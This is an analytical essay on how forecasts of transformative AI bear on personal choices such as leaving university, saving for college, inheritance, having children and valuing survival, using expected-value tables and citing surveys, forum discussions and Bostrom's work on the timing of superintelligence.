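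Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University in 2022, when he was a sophomore. He told Marketplace in 2023 that he didn't expect to go back for the remaining two years, because he saw a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within two decades. If "very high" means 90%, the annual hazard is again about 11%, and the extra earnings would justify returning. But Clymer also wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help prevent a catastrophe. An officemate at the Center for AI Safety had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast. For someone who expects to do urgent work, the main benefit of leaving is starting that work sooner, which a comparison of earnings leaves out.

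### What the calculation leaves out

Study can be enjoyable in itself, which lowers its net cost. If a student would pay $10,000 a year to study rather than work, the cost in the first example falls to $120,000 and the exact break-even hazard rises from 8.3% to 11.7%. Gupta (2026), in *Don’t drop out because an adult wants you to*, defends college on these grounds, arguing that its friendships and late-night conversations cannot be repeated. Gupta also cites research by Gallup and Purdue University in which graduates who had supportive professors, mentors and long projects in college were more likely to thrive later. This evidence is weaker because students who find mentors might have thrived anyway.

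Some of a degree's practical benefits also come early. Medicine and school teaching usually require one to enter, and many countries make it easier for graduates to get a work visa. A visa could matter in the unequal outcome if only residents of countries with large AI companies receive generous public payments.

Leaving university need not be permanent. Charles Muehlberger, a Princeton student, has taken a gap year to build an AI start-up, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Wall Street. Elite Students Are Spending Their Summers on Startup Dreams*. A student who does this gives up a year rather than the whole degree if the university keeps a place open. Another Princeton founder, Gauri Kshettry, still regards a degree as a safety net.

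The largest omission is the possibility that AI makes a degree less valuable without a singularity. If the wage gain in the first example were $10,000 a year instead of $20,000, the break-even hazard would fall from 8.3% to 2.4%. A prospective student may therefore have more reason to worry about ordinary automation than about a singularity.

Employers don't expect degrees to lose their value soon. *Employers' Confidence in Higher Education Undaunted by AI* (Marken and Ash, 2026) reports that most prefer candidates with a degree, and nearly half think AI will make degrees more important within five years. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *how do i plan my life* suggests a reason. When every applicant can use AI to do well on a work test, employers may rely more on credentials to tell them apart.

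But AI also makes it easier to earn a credential without the ability it should certify. Huxiu's *模型一代* (2026), based on interviews with more than thirty students, teachers and AI workers in China, describes someone who used AI to produce four acceptable papers in a week. Teachers have responded with closed-book exams and in-person questioning, though the models change faster than schools can update their rules. A degree is likely to keep its value as a signal of ability only where universities find reliable ways to test students.

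### Students who left and students who changed subject

The students who have left recently seem to have done so more for money and influence than because they thought study was pointless. A roommate of Huxiu's reporter left an American doctorate this year for a Silicon Valley company that pays more than $1 million a year. Interns at Chinese AI companies can earn 3,000 yuan a day, which the reporter, who studied humanities at Tsinghua University, had considered an ideal monthly wage. They may also have 80 graphics processors to work with, compared with eight in a university laboratory. One doctoral student in AI estimated that the share of people around them who dropped out had risen from 30% to nearly 50%. Someone with a million-dollar offer gives up a million dollars for each further year of study, so leaving may make sense even at a hazard of zero.

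Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advises promising students to join AI laboratories before they graduate, and says that people hired this way have done exceptionally well (Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*). But laboratories hire only the most impressive applicants without degrees, so their success is weak evidence of how an average student who left would fare. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of interns in August that four years is too long for college (TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college*, 2026). Ann Miura-Ko, a venture capitalist who could profit from students' companies, nevertheless urged young founders at Yale's summer programme to stay enrolled, because it is hard to know early whether an idea will become a very large business.

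Undergraduate enrolment in the United States is still growing overall, but it is falling in computer science. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, after growing by 2.4% the year before (Higher Ed Dive, *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%*, 2026). The number of computer science undergraduates at four-year colleges fell by 12.4% in the same year, while engineering and the health professions each grew by more than 6%. These figures are preliminary and come from 46% of the institutions that report to the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, computer science enrolment has fallen by 18.4% among undergraduates and 27.1% among graduate students (Rembert, *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*).

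Students seem to be moving out of computer science, where AI threatens their first job, but enrolment isn't falling in every subject, as it should be if many young people believed that no degree would matter. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was already 7% in 2024. But AI isn't the only cause of the decline in computer science enrolment. In KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026), Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse also attributed the previous year's drop to fewer international students.

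In polling by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42% of students working towards a bachelor's degree had reconsidered their subject because of AI, and 16% of college students had changed their programme (Zhang and Johnson, *AI has students rethinking their majors*). A survey of more than 9,500 first-year students by the education firm EAB found that roughly 10% had already switched (U.S. News, *Q&A*, 2026). Josephine Timperman, a student in Ohio, moved from business analytics to marketing to develop skills she thinks AI can't replace (Los Angeles Times, *College students are in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors*, 2026). Students can often change subject to guard against AI without losing much progress, because most of the credits they have already earned still count. But nobody knows which subjects are safe, and students who all move to the same one may face more competition for jobs.

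### What parents want their children to learn

Parents of young children have to guess much further ahead. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, compares them to parents training a child as a blacksmith or shoemaker in 1750, before factories replaced those trades. She adds that giving up on the trades in 1750 would have been premature, because the change took a long time. She doesn't want to wrongly expect a strange future and leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal one.

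Her children therefore go to the local public school. Judging by how they felt during the pandemic, she thinks they would be less happy without school, even if it turned out to be useless as preparation. The family does travel more, and the children sometimes miss lessons as a result. She believes that in many futures either no preparation will help or what helps will be too strange to predict, so she plans for the futures where some recognisable skills still matter.

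The parents Wise quotes put little weight on particular careers. One warns against letting a child build their self-image around having a career at all. Others want their children to be happy, healthy and curious, to solve problems, and to have hobbies they enjoy. Commenters suggest teaching practical skills, such as repairing appliances and growing food, and allowing free play so that children learn to settle disputes themselves. A father of four sons points out that his job didn't exist when he was their age, so nobody could have recommended it to him.

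This advice has a good case in terms of expected value. A skill that is useful only for earning wages helps only in the ordinary outcome, which has a probability of 40%. The ability to make friends or fill free time well could also help in the unequal and post-scarcity outcomes, which brings the total to 90%, and it benefits the child now. But parents know much less about how to make a child curious or resilient than schools know about how to teach algebra.

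Parents disagree most about how early children should use AI. Some encourage children to start young so that they will be comfortable with it. Wise thinks the risk that a child becomes emotionally attached to an AI system currently outweighs that benefit. What children learn now may also soon be outdated, since the tools a seven-year-old uses today will hardly resemble those they use at twenty.

### College funds

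Sharon and Anton Korinek had children aged 8 and 6 in 2023 and were not saving for their education. "Our kids aren't going to college," Sharon told Marketplace, and her husband agreed. They expected AI to become smarter than most people, and opening a 529 plan (an American account whose growth is tax-free if the family spends it on education) seemed absurd to them. The money they didn't save for college helped pay for more expensive holidays.

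At a hazard of 5% a year from 2023, their older child would have had a 60% chance of turning 18 in an ordinary world, and the younger one 54%. A newborn's chance is 40%, the same as the illustrative probability of the ordinary outcome, so the four outcomes apply directly to money that parents set aside at birth.

| Outcome | Probability | College fund | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | Worthless | Worthless |
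| Post-scarcity | 30% | Almost worthless | Almost worthless |
| Unequal | 20% | Little use for tuition, but possibly decisive as capital | Possibly decisive |
| Ordinary | 40% | Pays for education | Useful as usual |

The Korineks' forecast is a much stronger reason not to reserve money for tuition than it is to spend that money. If their children will never be able to earn a living, money from their parents could matter more than a degree would have.

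Not saving for college is less dangerous than not saving for retirement, because a family that wrongly expected not to need the money can still pay part of the cost from income or take out a loan. As the financial adviser Jonathan Codispoti says in Kiplinger's *Rising College Tuition, 529s and AI*, "You can borrow for college. You can't borrow for retirement." He advises clients to fill their retirement accounts first. Borrowing when the child is 18 also lets a family see whether there is still a reason to study before it commits any money, which saving from birth does not. For families aiming at the most expensive colleges, Codispoti mentions putting up to $95,000 per child into a 529 plan in a single year, which gives the money longer to grow but means committing it before the family knows whether it will be needed.

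Money that can be used for anything is worth more than money tied to tuition when nobody knows whether the child will study. Suppose parents invest $10,000 at birth and it grows by 7% a year, to about $33,800 after 18 years. With a 15% tax on gains in an ordinary account, and a 24% income tax plus a 10% penalty on the gains in a 529 plan spent on anything but education, the family ends up with these amounts:

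| | Spent on education | Spent on anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 529 plan | $33,800 | $25,700 |
| Ordinary account | $30,200 | $30,200 |

The 529 plan leaves the family about $3,600 better off than an ordinary account if the child studies, and $4,500 worse off if not. Suppose the child is certain to study in the ordinary outcome, and the family needs the money for living costs in the unequal one. Let *k* again be the wellbeing from a dollar in the unequal outcome, relative to the ordinary one. The plan's expected advantage is 0.4 × 3,600 and its expected disadvantage is 0.2 × *k* × 4,500, so the ordinary account is better if *k* is above about 1.6. If the child has only a 75% chance of studying in the ordinary outcome, that threshold falls to about 0.7.

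The rules have become less strict, which narrows the difference. Families can move the money to another beneficiary, and US law now lets them transfer a limited amount to the child's Roth IRA. Congress has also extended the permitted uses to trade schools, apprenticeships and professional certificates, according to the College Savings Foundation's *Parents Will Fund New Definition of Higher Ed* (2026). These changes help a child who becomes a plumber, but they help much less in the unequal outcome, where training of any kind may no longer lead to a job and the family needs cash.

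The Korineks' choice has not become the norm. In a survey by the investment firm Fidelity, a record 84% of American parents were saving for college in 2026, up from 74% in 2024 (The College Investor's *Fidelity* (2026)). *Student debt drives parents toward 529 plans, Fidelity finds* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a strong majority named their own experience of student debt as a reason. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) reports cuts amid fears about AI and jobs. These findings are compatible, since a parent who saves less is still saving. In a Harris Poll of 921 parents for the finance company Credit Karma, 24% were adjusting their expectations about a four-year college because of AI (WSOC-TV's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids' futures*). Fidelity and Credit Karma both sell financial services to families. None of these figures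 separates parents who expect a singularity from those who only doubt that a degree will lead to a good job.

### Inheritance

An inheritance usually comes much later than a tuition bill. If a parent who is 35 now dies at 85, the probability that their children inherit in an ordinary world is 22% at a 3% annual hazard, and only 8% at 5%. For a gift made ten years from now, the probabilities are 74% and 60%. The earlier gift might also help more, because a child in their twenties often needs a deposit for a home more than a child of fifty needs an inheritance.

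In the unequal outcome, when parents give money matters less than whether the family still owns anything. A parent who has kept the money can start supporting a child when wages disappear. Until then, the same savings can cover the parent's old age, the child's education or a period of unemployment for either of them. A parent who gives everything away early loses that flexibility and risks poverty if the world carries on as usual. Waiting until death is also risky, because better medicine could delay a bequest for decades while the child has no income.

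How much the money would matter depends on returns, the number of heirs and public support. If $300,000 earns 5% a year above inflation, it provides $15,000 a year for an only child, or $5,000 each for three. At 30%, each of the three would receive $30,000 a year, enough to live on modestly without spending the capital. Without generous public payments, an heir who spent the capital could not rebuild it by working, so parents who take the unequal outcome seriously have a reason both to leave their children money and to teach them how to manage it.

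## Having a child

Parents can reduce how much they save for college, but the decision to have a child is all-or-nothing and irreversible. Zvi Mowshowitz advises people who fear AI to have children anyway. He thinks children make the world better even if it then ends, and he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. He adds that children give their parents hope and something to protect. A couple who accept these reasons may still wonder whether to wait.

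### The child's life in each outcome

Suppose a year of good life is worth 1 to the person who lives it, an ordinary life lasts 80 years, and life in the unequal outcome is half as good. Suppose also that extinction would happen when the child is 10, if it happens at all.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of the child's life | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Post-scarcity | 30% | 80 | 24 |
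| Unequal | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 100% | | 65 |

The post-scarcity figure is cautious because medicine might extend life far beyond 80 years. That possibility matters even more for decisions about one's own health. Extinction barely affects the total, which would still be 64 if ten years of life counted for nothing. Extinction alone would bring the total below zero only if a life that ended at 10 were eight times as bad as an ordinary life is good.

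The chance that a child would die young matters much more on a darker forecast. One writer on LessWrong thinks advanced AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and does not expect to have children. If the chance of surviving those 20 years is one half and the risk is the same every year, a baby born now would live through about 14 of them on average. A commenter told the writer that raising a family was still more than 90% likely to work out, but later put the risk of everyone dying in that time at well under 1%, so the two disagreed mostly about AI.

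### Is a short life worth having?

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise thinks it is fairly clear that a reasonably happy person is better off living and dying early than never being born. She thinks most children enjoy life by about age one, so even 5 or 10 years would be well worth it to them. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer. That is weak evidence, because a child has little reason to give a parent any other answer. Wise says there is no good data on children's happiness.

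The forum discussion *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* opens with a different worry, that a doomed child's happiness might be false and meaningless if childhood joy depends on hope for the future. A parent of a toddler answered that their own childhood happiness came from books and games, and that they never thought about the future. This is a good reply about how childhood feels, but someone might still believe that a life without adult love or work is badly incomplete. An incomplete life can be much worse than a full one and still better than none, so this objection needs a further argument that early death makes the years before it bad.

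Another reply is that about half of all children once died before they were 15, so if an even chance of early death were reason enough not to have children, hardly anyone should have had them before industrialisation. One critic answered that those parents hoped each child would grow up, whereas an AI pessimist expects the child to die. But a parent who knows the odds can hope in either case. A better objection is that people in the past had few reliable ways to avoid having children and often needed their labour, so their having families is poor evidence that they had weighed the risk and found it acceptable.

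A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the risks also differ in how they fall on a family. Suppose two siblings each have an even chance of reaching adulthood. If their fates are independent, as with many childhood illnesses, the parents have a 25% chance of losing both. If both children's survival depends on whether a single catastrophe happens, the chance is 50%. Each child faces the same risk either way, but the difference matters to parents who above all want at least one child to grow up. On the other hand, parents who die in the same catastrophe don't have to live with the loss.

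### Can being created benefit someone?

The total of 65 is a reason to have the child only if being created can be good for the person created. Some philosophers deny this. They argue that benefiting someone means making that person better off than they would otherwise have been, and that someone who never exists is neither well nor badly off.

The best reply is that the same reasoning implies existence can't be bad for anyone either. The certainty that a child would suffer horribly from birth to death would then be no objection to having that child, which almost nobody accepts. It seems more sensible to say that a life can be good or bad for the person living it, without comparing it to not existing.

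Many people prefer an asymmetrical view, on which a child's expected misery is a reason against having it but its expected happiness is no reason in favour. The strict form of this view ignores the positive numbers in the table, so any chance of a miserable life is enough to rule out having a child. But every child has some chance of a miserable life, with or without AI, so the strict form would forbid having children at all. A milder form lets expected happiness offset the risk of misery without creating a duty to have children. On that view, a total of 65 means that either choice is permissible. This seems the most reasonable version, and it leaves the decision mostly to the parents' own wishes.

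Antinatalists, who think creating any human life is wrong, accept the strict conclusion. One commented on Wise's essay that giving birth is unfair to children because they will certainly die, and that millions of people wish they had never been born. Another commenter replied that billions of people are glad to be alive. That answers the objection only if one person's gladness can make up for another's misery, which antinatalists often deny. Their argument is hard to refute outright, but it doesn't depend on AI, so someone who would have rejected it in a world without AI needs a further reason to accept it now.

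### The chance of a life worse than death

Wise's argument assumes that death is the worst thing that can happen to her children. She says she hasn't thought through futures with dystopia or torture, and tells undecided readers to think about them more than she has. Others worry about an AI that keeps people alive for its own purposes, or about whoever controls a machine powerful enough to inflict endless suffering.

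Suppose such a life has a probability of 1%, taken from the 20% for the unequal outcome. The other outcomes in the table then contribute 64.6 to the expected value of the child's life, which stays positive unless the terrible life is worse than −6,460, or about 81 times as bad as an ordinary life is good. If the probability is 0.1%, the terrible life would have to be over 800 times as bad.

Those limits look safe for a life of normal length, but a superintelligence might be able to keep a person alive for much longer. A 1% chance of 10,000 years of misery at −1 a year would contribute −100, enough to outweigh everything else. But anyone who counts such long lives in the worst case should also count them in the best case. If the post-scarcity life also lasts 10,000 years, it contributes 3,000 instead of 24. The child's prospects would then be bad only if a year of misery counted for more than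 about 30 years of happiness.

Some people do weigh suffering that heavily. One commenter on LessWrong would refuse a 99.99% chance of utopia if there were any chance of a thousand years of torture. But if no amount of happiness can justify any chance of extreme suffering, nobody should have had children before AI either, since some people have always suffered terribly. Giving suffering a heavy but finite weight avoids this conclusion. Someone who multiplies misery by 100 and puts the chance of the terrible outcome at 1% has a consistent reason not to have a child, though the reason depends on a probability nobody knows how to estimate.

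### What parents pay and receive, and when

One participant in the discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024* called having children "basically a freeroll", meaning a bet with nothing to lose. The participant's reasoning was that having them is great if AI goes well, and the choice won't have mattered if AI kills everyone. This uses the irrelevance argument as a reason to have children, but it leaves out what happens before the singularity. From the first week, parents lose sleep, time and money, but they may also enjoy their children, whereas savers have to wait years to benefit from a pension.

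Opinions differ about whether the rewards or the hardships of having a child come first. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected a baby that year despite being among the gloomiest forecasters, wrote that parents often spend one to three years in a worse state that they couldn't sustain forever. Another commenter therefore advised prospective parents to estimate when the rewards would overtake the hardships. But a parent in the 2024 discussion had assumed that a child would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, they suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

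Suppose the parents lose 2 units in each of the first two years and gain 1 in each of the next eighteen. They break even at the end of the sixth year and gain 14 units overall. Only extinction removes these rewards, because parents in the post-scarcity outcome still have their child. The illustrative 10% chance of extinction over 30 years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 0.35%.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected value to parents | Share of the original value | Same for a pension paid after 30 years |
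|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.35% | 13.3 | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 9.0 | 64% | 40% |
| 5% | 6.6 | 47% | 21% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | −0.4 | none | 0.1% |

The break-even risk is about 18% a year. Someone who expects disaster in about two years has good reason not to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant, as the staff member also said. Most forecasts are much less extreme, and the break-even risk would be higher for parents who enjoy babies.

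Fear can reduce the expected value of having a child more than the risk itself does. Several parents describe a protectiveness unlike anything they had felt before, and a new parent commenting on Wise's essay had not foreseen how hard it would be to want a good world for a daughter and be unable to ensure it. In the CNN report *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), Liz Black, a writer with a three-year-old son, describes the threat as a constant noise at the back of her mind. If such dread takes away 0.3 units a year, the expected value at a 3% yearly risk falls from 9.0 to 4.6. Parents suffer this loss even if the world turns out to be safe, so a person who already finds the subject unbearable has a stronger reason to hesitate than someone calmer with the same forecast.

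### Having a child now or later

Waiting would let a couple have a child after they know which outcome has occurred. In the post-scarcity outcome, they might have one in safer and richer conditions, perhaps with medicine that makes age irrelevant. In the extinction outcome, they would miss the chance, and in the other two they might be too old by then.

On the scale used for the child's life, waiting loses 1 unit from the extinction outcome. The unequal and ordinary outcomes are together worth 40 units, and waiting loses 40 times the chance that the couple becomes unable to have a child. Waiting brings a gain only in the post-scarcity outcome, so the couple must multiply that gain by the outcome's probability, 0.3.

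| Chance of becoming unable to have a child | Expected loss from waiting | Extra value a post-scarcity birth must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 10 |
| 20% | 9 | 30 |
| 50% | 21 | 70 |

An extra value of 30 is hard to reach, because a child born today would live in the post-scarcity world too. If that world arrives in ten years, waiting improves only the ten years before it. The gain would be 10 if those years were worth nothing to a child born today, but for most children they are worth a good deal, so the gain is smaller. A couple could also have one child now and another later. So for the child's sake alone, the hope of abundance is a poor reason to wait.

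Waiting makes more sense for someone who fears that their child could have a life worse than death. If the couple would recognise such a future before conceiving, waiting spares a child from it. With a 1% chance of that future and a 20% chance of becoming unable to have children, waiting is better if the terrible life is more than about 11 times as bad as an ordinary one is good. Never having a child was better only above a factor of 81. A couple whose estimate falls between the two therefore has reason to delay having a child, but not to rule it out.

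Short timelines also make it easier to wait. A 25-year-old who expects the outcome to be clear within five years risks little by waiting, while a 38-year-old who expects it to take twenty is deciding whether to have children at all. One opponent of having children under present conditions wrote in 2012 that people should wait until they understood better what to hope for. By the 2024 discussion, this person expected superintelligence within five years and saw little time left to wait. But forecasts get pushed back, and someone who postpones the decision each time will eventually be too old to have children. Another participant gave a practical reason to have any children early: older children will need less of their parents' attention when rapid changes begin to require it.

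Ordinary postponement already leaves people with fewer children than they wanted. *Recul des naissances*, a French-language Swissinfo report, cites earlier studies that put the gap in Switzerland at clearly more than half a child per person. After the 2008 financial crisis, births fell and then partly recovered, but each delay raised the chance that some births would never happen.

The pessimistic LessWrong writer also rejects having children after a singularity. The writer expects that technology could simulate family life in today's world, but argues that the simulated children would either feel nothing or be real people forced to live in a worse world than necessary. A commenter asked why the writer wouldn't raise real children in the good new world instead. The writer's argument rules out only recreating the present.

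### What people who work on AI have decided

For his documentary *The AI Doc*, the film-maker Daniel Roher, who had recently become a father, asked leading figures in AI about having children now. According to *Movie Review* (Mowshowitz, 2026), many of those who think AI may kill everyone, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, would not have a child now, though they don't try to dissuade others. Dario Amodei of Anthropic tells people to do what they would have done anyway. *AI era should you have children* (Lee), citing Business Insider, reports that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, calls it "a really good time to have children" and might have another. The heads of AI companies have a commercial interest in sounding hopeful, but actually having another child is stronger evidence of sincerity than a hopeful statement.

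David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has long warned of extinction, has no children, partly because of what might happen if people lose control of AI. One participant in the forum discussion gave up plans for a second child when their estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 rose from 30% to over 70%. The expectant parent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was at least as pessimistic, so forecasts alone don't explain who has children.

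Work explains some of the difference. The participant who stopped at one child was trying to reduce the risk from AI and thought that a second would get in the way. Mowshowitz would make an exception only for a very few people who are uniquely placed to help. He argues that nobody can do creative work all day and that children teach their parents things that help them think about AI. Wise doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. She accepts either choice about whether to put work first, but thinks it would harm the field if giving up children became a sign of dedication.

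### Births under earlier threats

In October 1962, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war for about two weeks. Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, used the crisis to test how people respond to a sudden risk of death. They compared the change in births in states that were near Cuba or had many military installations with the change in other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends that affected all states equally. Births rose in the more exposed states, and they suggest that people who feared imminent death stopped caring about the distant future.

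The published version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), reports a different geographic pattern, with births rising in states with more military installations and falling in states far from Cuba. People who expected to be killed may have had more sex or been less careful about contraception, while those who expected to survive into a ruined country avoided having children. The crisis had no average effect on births across the country, and the surges near Cuba came eight to ten months after it, according to highlights quoted in Dupuy Institute's *We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (2018).

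The distinction between dying in the blast and living through the aftermath is useful for AI, since the unequal outcome is more like the aftermath. But distance from Cuba is a crude measure of what people feared, and states near Cuba differ from distant ones in many other ways. Troop movements could also have affected births near bases. Because the scare lasted only two weeks, it can show how couples act in a panic but not how they plan a family under a threat that lasts for years.

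Studies of other emergencies, cited by Raschky and Wang, found more births in Oklahoma County after the 1995 bombing and in New York after Pearl Harbor, but fewer after severe hurricane warnings. PRB's *Why we don't expect a baby boom after 9/11* warns that stories of crisis babies spread easily, because nine months after any event at least one local hospital will have an unusually busy week. The 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States led to widespread stories of a baby boom but had no effect on fertility rates.

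Pollsters have often measured worry about AI, but rarely whether that worry changes people's plans to have children. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults surveyed in June felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In polling that CNN reported in September, 64% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.

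Surveys on climate change offer a closer comparison. *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant* cites a 2024 study of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25, in which just over half said climate change made them hesitant to have children. But people who hesitate may still decide to have children. When Pew asked 770 adults under 50 why they were unlikely to have children, 57% said they didn't want any, and 38% cited the state of the world apart from the environment.

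US births have fallen by about 23% since 2007, according to The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?*, and for most of that period the public didn't worry much about AI. Swissinfo has so far found no break in birth figures that AI could explain. The demographers it interviewed are more concerned about AI's effect on jobs than about extinction. Laura Bernardi of the University of Lausanne thinks AI's threat to employment is one of several pressures, along with housing and living costs, that could keep births low for a long time.

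## Staying alive until a singularity

Protecting one's own life may become more valuable if a singularity is coming, even though most other preparations for the future lose value. *Prudential implications of the most important century*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extra years of life expectancy are immensely valuable to a self-interested person because they raise the chance of still being alive when immortality becomes possible. If medicine after a singularity could keep people alive for centuries, someone who died shortly before the singularity would lose those centuries as well as an ordinary old age.

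### Eight times as much, or 7% more

Take a person who would have 40 years left in an ordinary world. Suppose extinction would come after 10 years, the post-scarcity outcome would give them 1,000 years, and the other two outcomes would give them 40.

| Outcome | Probability | Remaining years | Probability × years | Same at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
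| Post-scarcity | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 10.0 |
| Unequal | 20% | 40 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 40 | 16 | 9.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 325 | 24.7 |

If every year counts equally, this person would lose 325 expected years by dying today, compared with 40 without a singularity, so avoiding a small risk of death is worth about eight times as much. At a 3% discount rate, the 325 expected years are worth 24.7 present years, only about 7% more than the 23.1 for the 40 ordinary years.

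The two answers differ because discounting removes almost all of the long life's value. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% as much as a year now, and one 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth as much. The 960 extra years are therefore worth about 10 present years, and a billion extra years would be worth hardly any more. A 30% chance of the long life adds 3.1 years, but the 10% chance of early extinction takes away 1.5. At a 5% discount rate, the two effects roughly cancel. At 1%, survival is worth about 1.5 times as much as in an ordinary world, and at 0.1%, about 5.5 times as much.

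The chance of dying is a common reason to discount the future, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that it is enough on its own to make a person discount exponentially. But the 1,000 years are already an average over people who die sooner and later, so discounting for mortality would count it twice. That leaves pure time preference, or impatience. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a person would rather have one more year now than 25 good years starting a century from now. That is hard to defend, since each of those years will be as good to live through as this one.

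There are better reasons to discount a little. Someone alive in 900 years may share few memories or aims with the person making decisions today, and it seems reasonable to care somewhat less about a self who has changed that much. Counting all years equally also makes the answer depend on how long a person could live, which nobody knows. A commenter on *How much should we value life* noted that the assumed lifespan could vary by ten orders of magnitude, and that assuming 100 trillion years would justify almost any precaution. The commenter doubted that this reflected the post author's real values and recommended exponential discounting, which keeps the total finite. The objection shows that equal counting gives unstable advice, but not that later years are worth less. A positive rate of 1% or lower seems easier to defend than either zero or 3%.

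Discounting limits how much extra years add to the value of survival, but improvements in the quality of those years can still add a great deal. If the post-scarcity outcome begins in ten years and makes each year twice as good, survival is worth 39% more than in an ordinary world, at a 3% discount rate. If it makes each year ten times as good, survival is worth about four times as much.

### A button that offers billions of years

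The LessWrong writer who doesn't expect to have children also imagines a button that has a 60% chance of killing the person who presses it and a 15% chance of transporting them into a utopia for billions of years. The writer would be very scared to press it, despite its enormous expected value.

Suppose the remaining 25% leaves an ordinary life of 40 years unchanged. Pressing the button is then worth 0.25 × 40 + 0.15 × *U*, where *U* is the value of the utopia in ordinary years. That exceeds 40 when *U* is above 200, or five times the ordinary life. A billion years of utopia are worth far more than that if every year counts equally. At a 3% discount rate, they are worth five times the ordinary life only if each year is at least 3.5 times as good as an ordinary one.

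Risk aversion about length of life might also explain the writer's fear. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He describes this preference with the same gamma that economists use for money, and sets it at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. With this gamma, the value of a life has no upper limit but grows more slowly than its length, so ten more years add less to a long life than to a short one, and the coin flip is a bad bet. The button is still a good bet, because the required length of the utopia rises only from 200 years to about 350.

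Someone who doesn't discount the future and wouldn't press the button for any length of utopia needs a bounded utility function, in which the value of a life approaches a ceiling. If no life can be worth more than five ordinary ones, the button is never worth pressing. When the same ceiling is applied to health decisions, the four outcomes give 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, so surviving is worth at most about 2.1 times as much as in an ordinary world. A person who refuses the button for this reason can't consistently use the eightfold figure when deciding whether to ride a motorcycle.

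Bounded utility also prevents tiny chances of vast rewards from dominating a person's decisions. Without a bound or a discount, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion good years is worth 1,000 years, more than an ordinary life. The person would have to obey whoever made the largest promise they couldn't rule out. With a ceiling of five ordinary lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of utopia is worth less than two hours. But someone near the ceiling must regard another million happy years as almost worthless, which is also hard to believe. The illustrative 30% chance of post-scarcity isn't tiny, so a person can reasonably take it seriously while ignoring one-in-a-billion promises, provided the 30% rests on better evidence than the promises do.

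### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom's paper is about when society should build superintelligence, not how individuals should look after their health. He considers only people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years.

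Suppose launching it today would kill everyone with probability *x*. Life expectancy rises if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. More generally, the launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Discounting again makes a great difference. Adding 3% to both death rates in the formula lowers the original limit from 97% to 44%.

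Bostrom then models delaying the technology while researchers make it safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people who would have benefited die before the technology arrives. The table shows the best length of delay if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| How Bostrom counts years | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
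| All years equal | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same, with life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same, with gamma at 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The optimal delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting only means that more people die, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most once they can test the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before its full release.

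Old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, because they are less likely to survive a delay. At a 3% discount rate and with no change in quality of life, the formula implies that someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 76%, and someone with 60 years left only 34%. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose.

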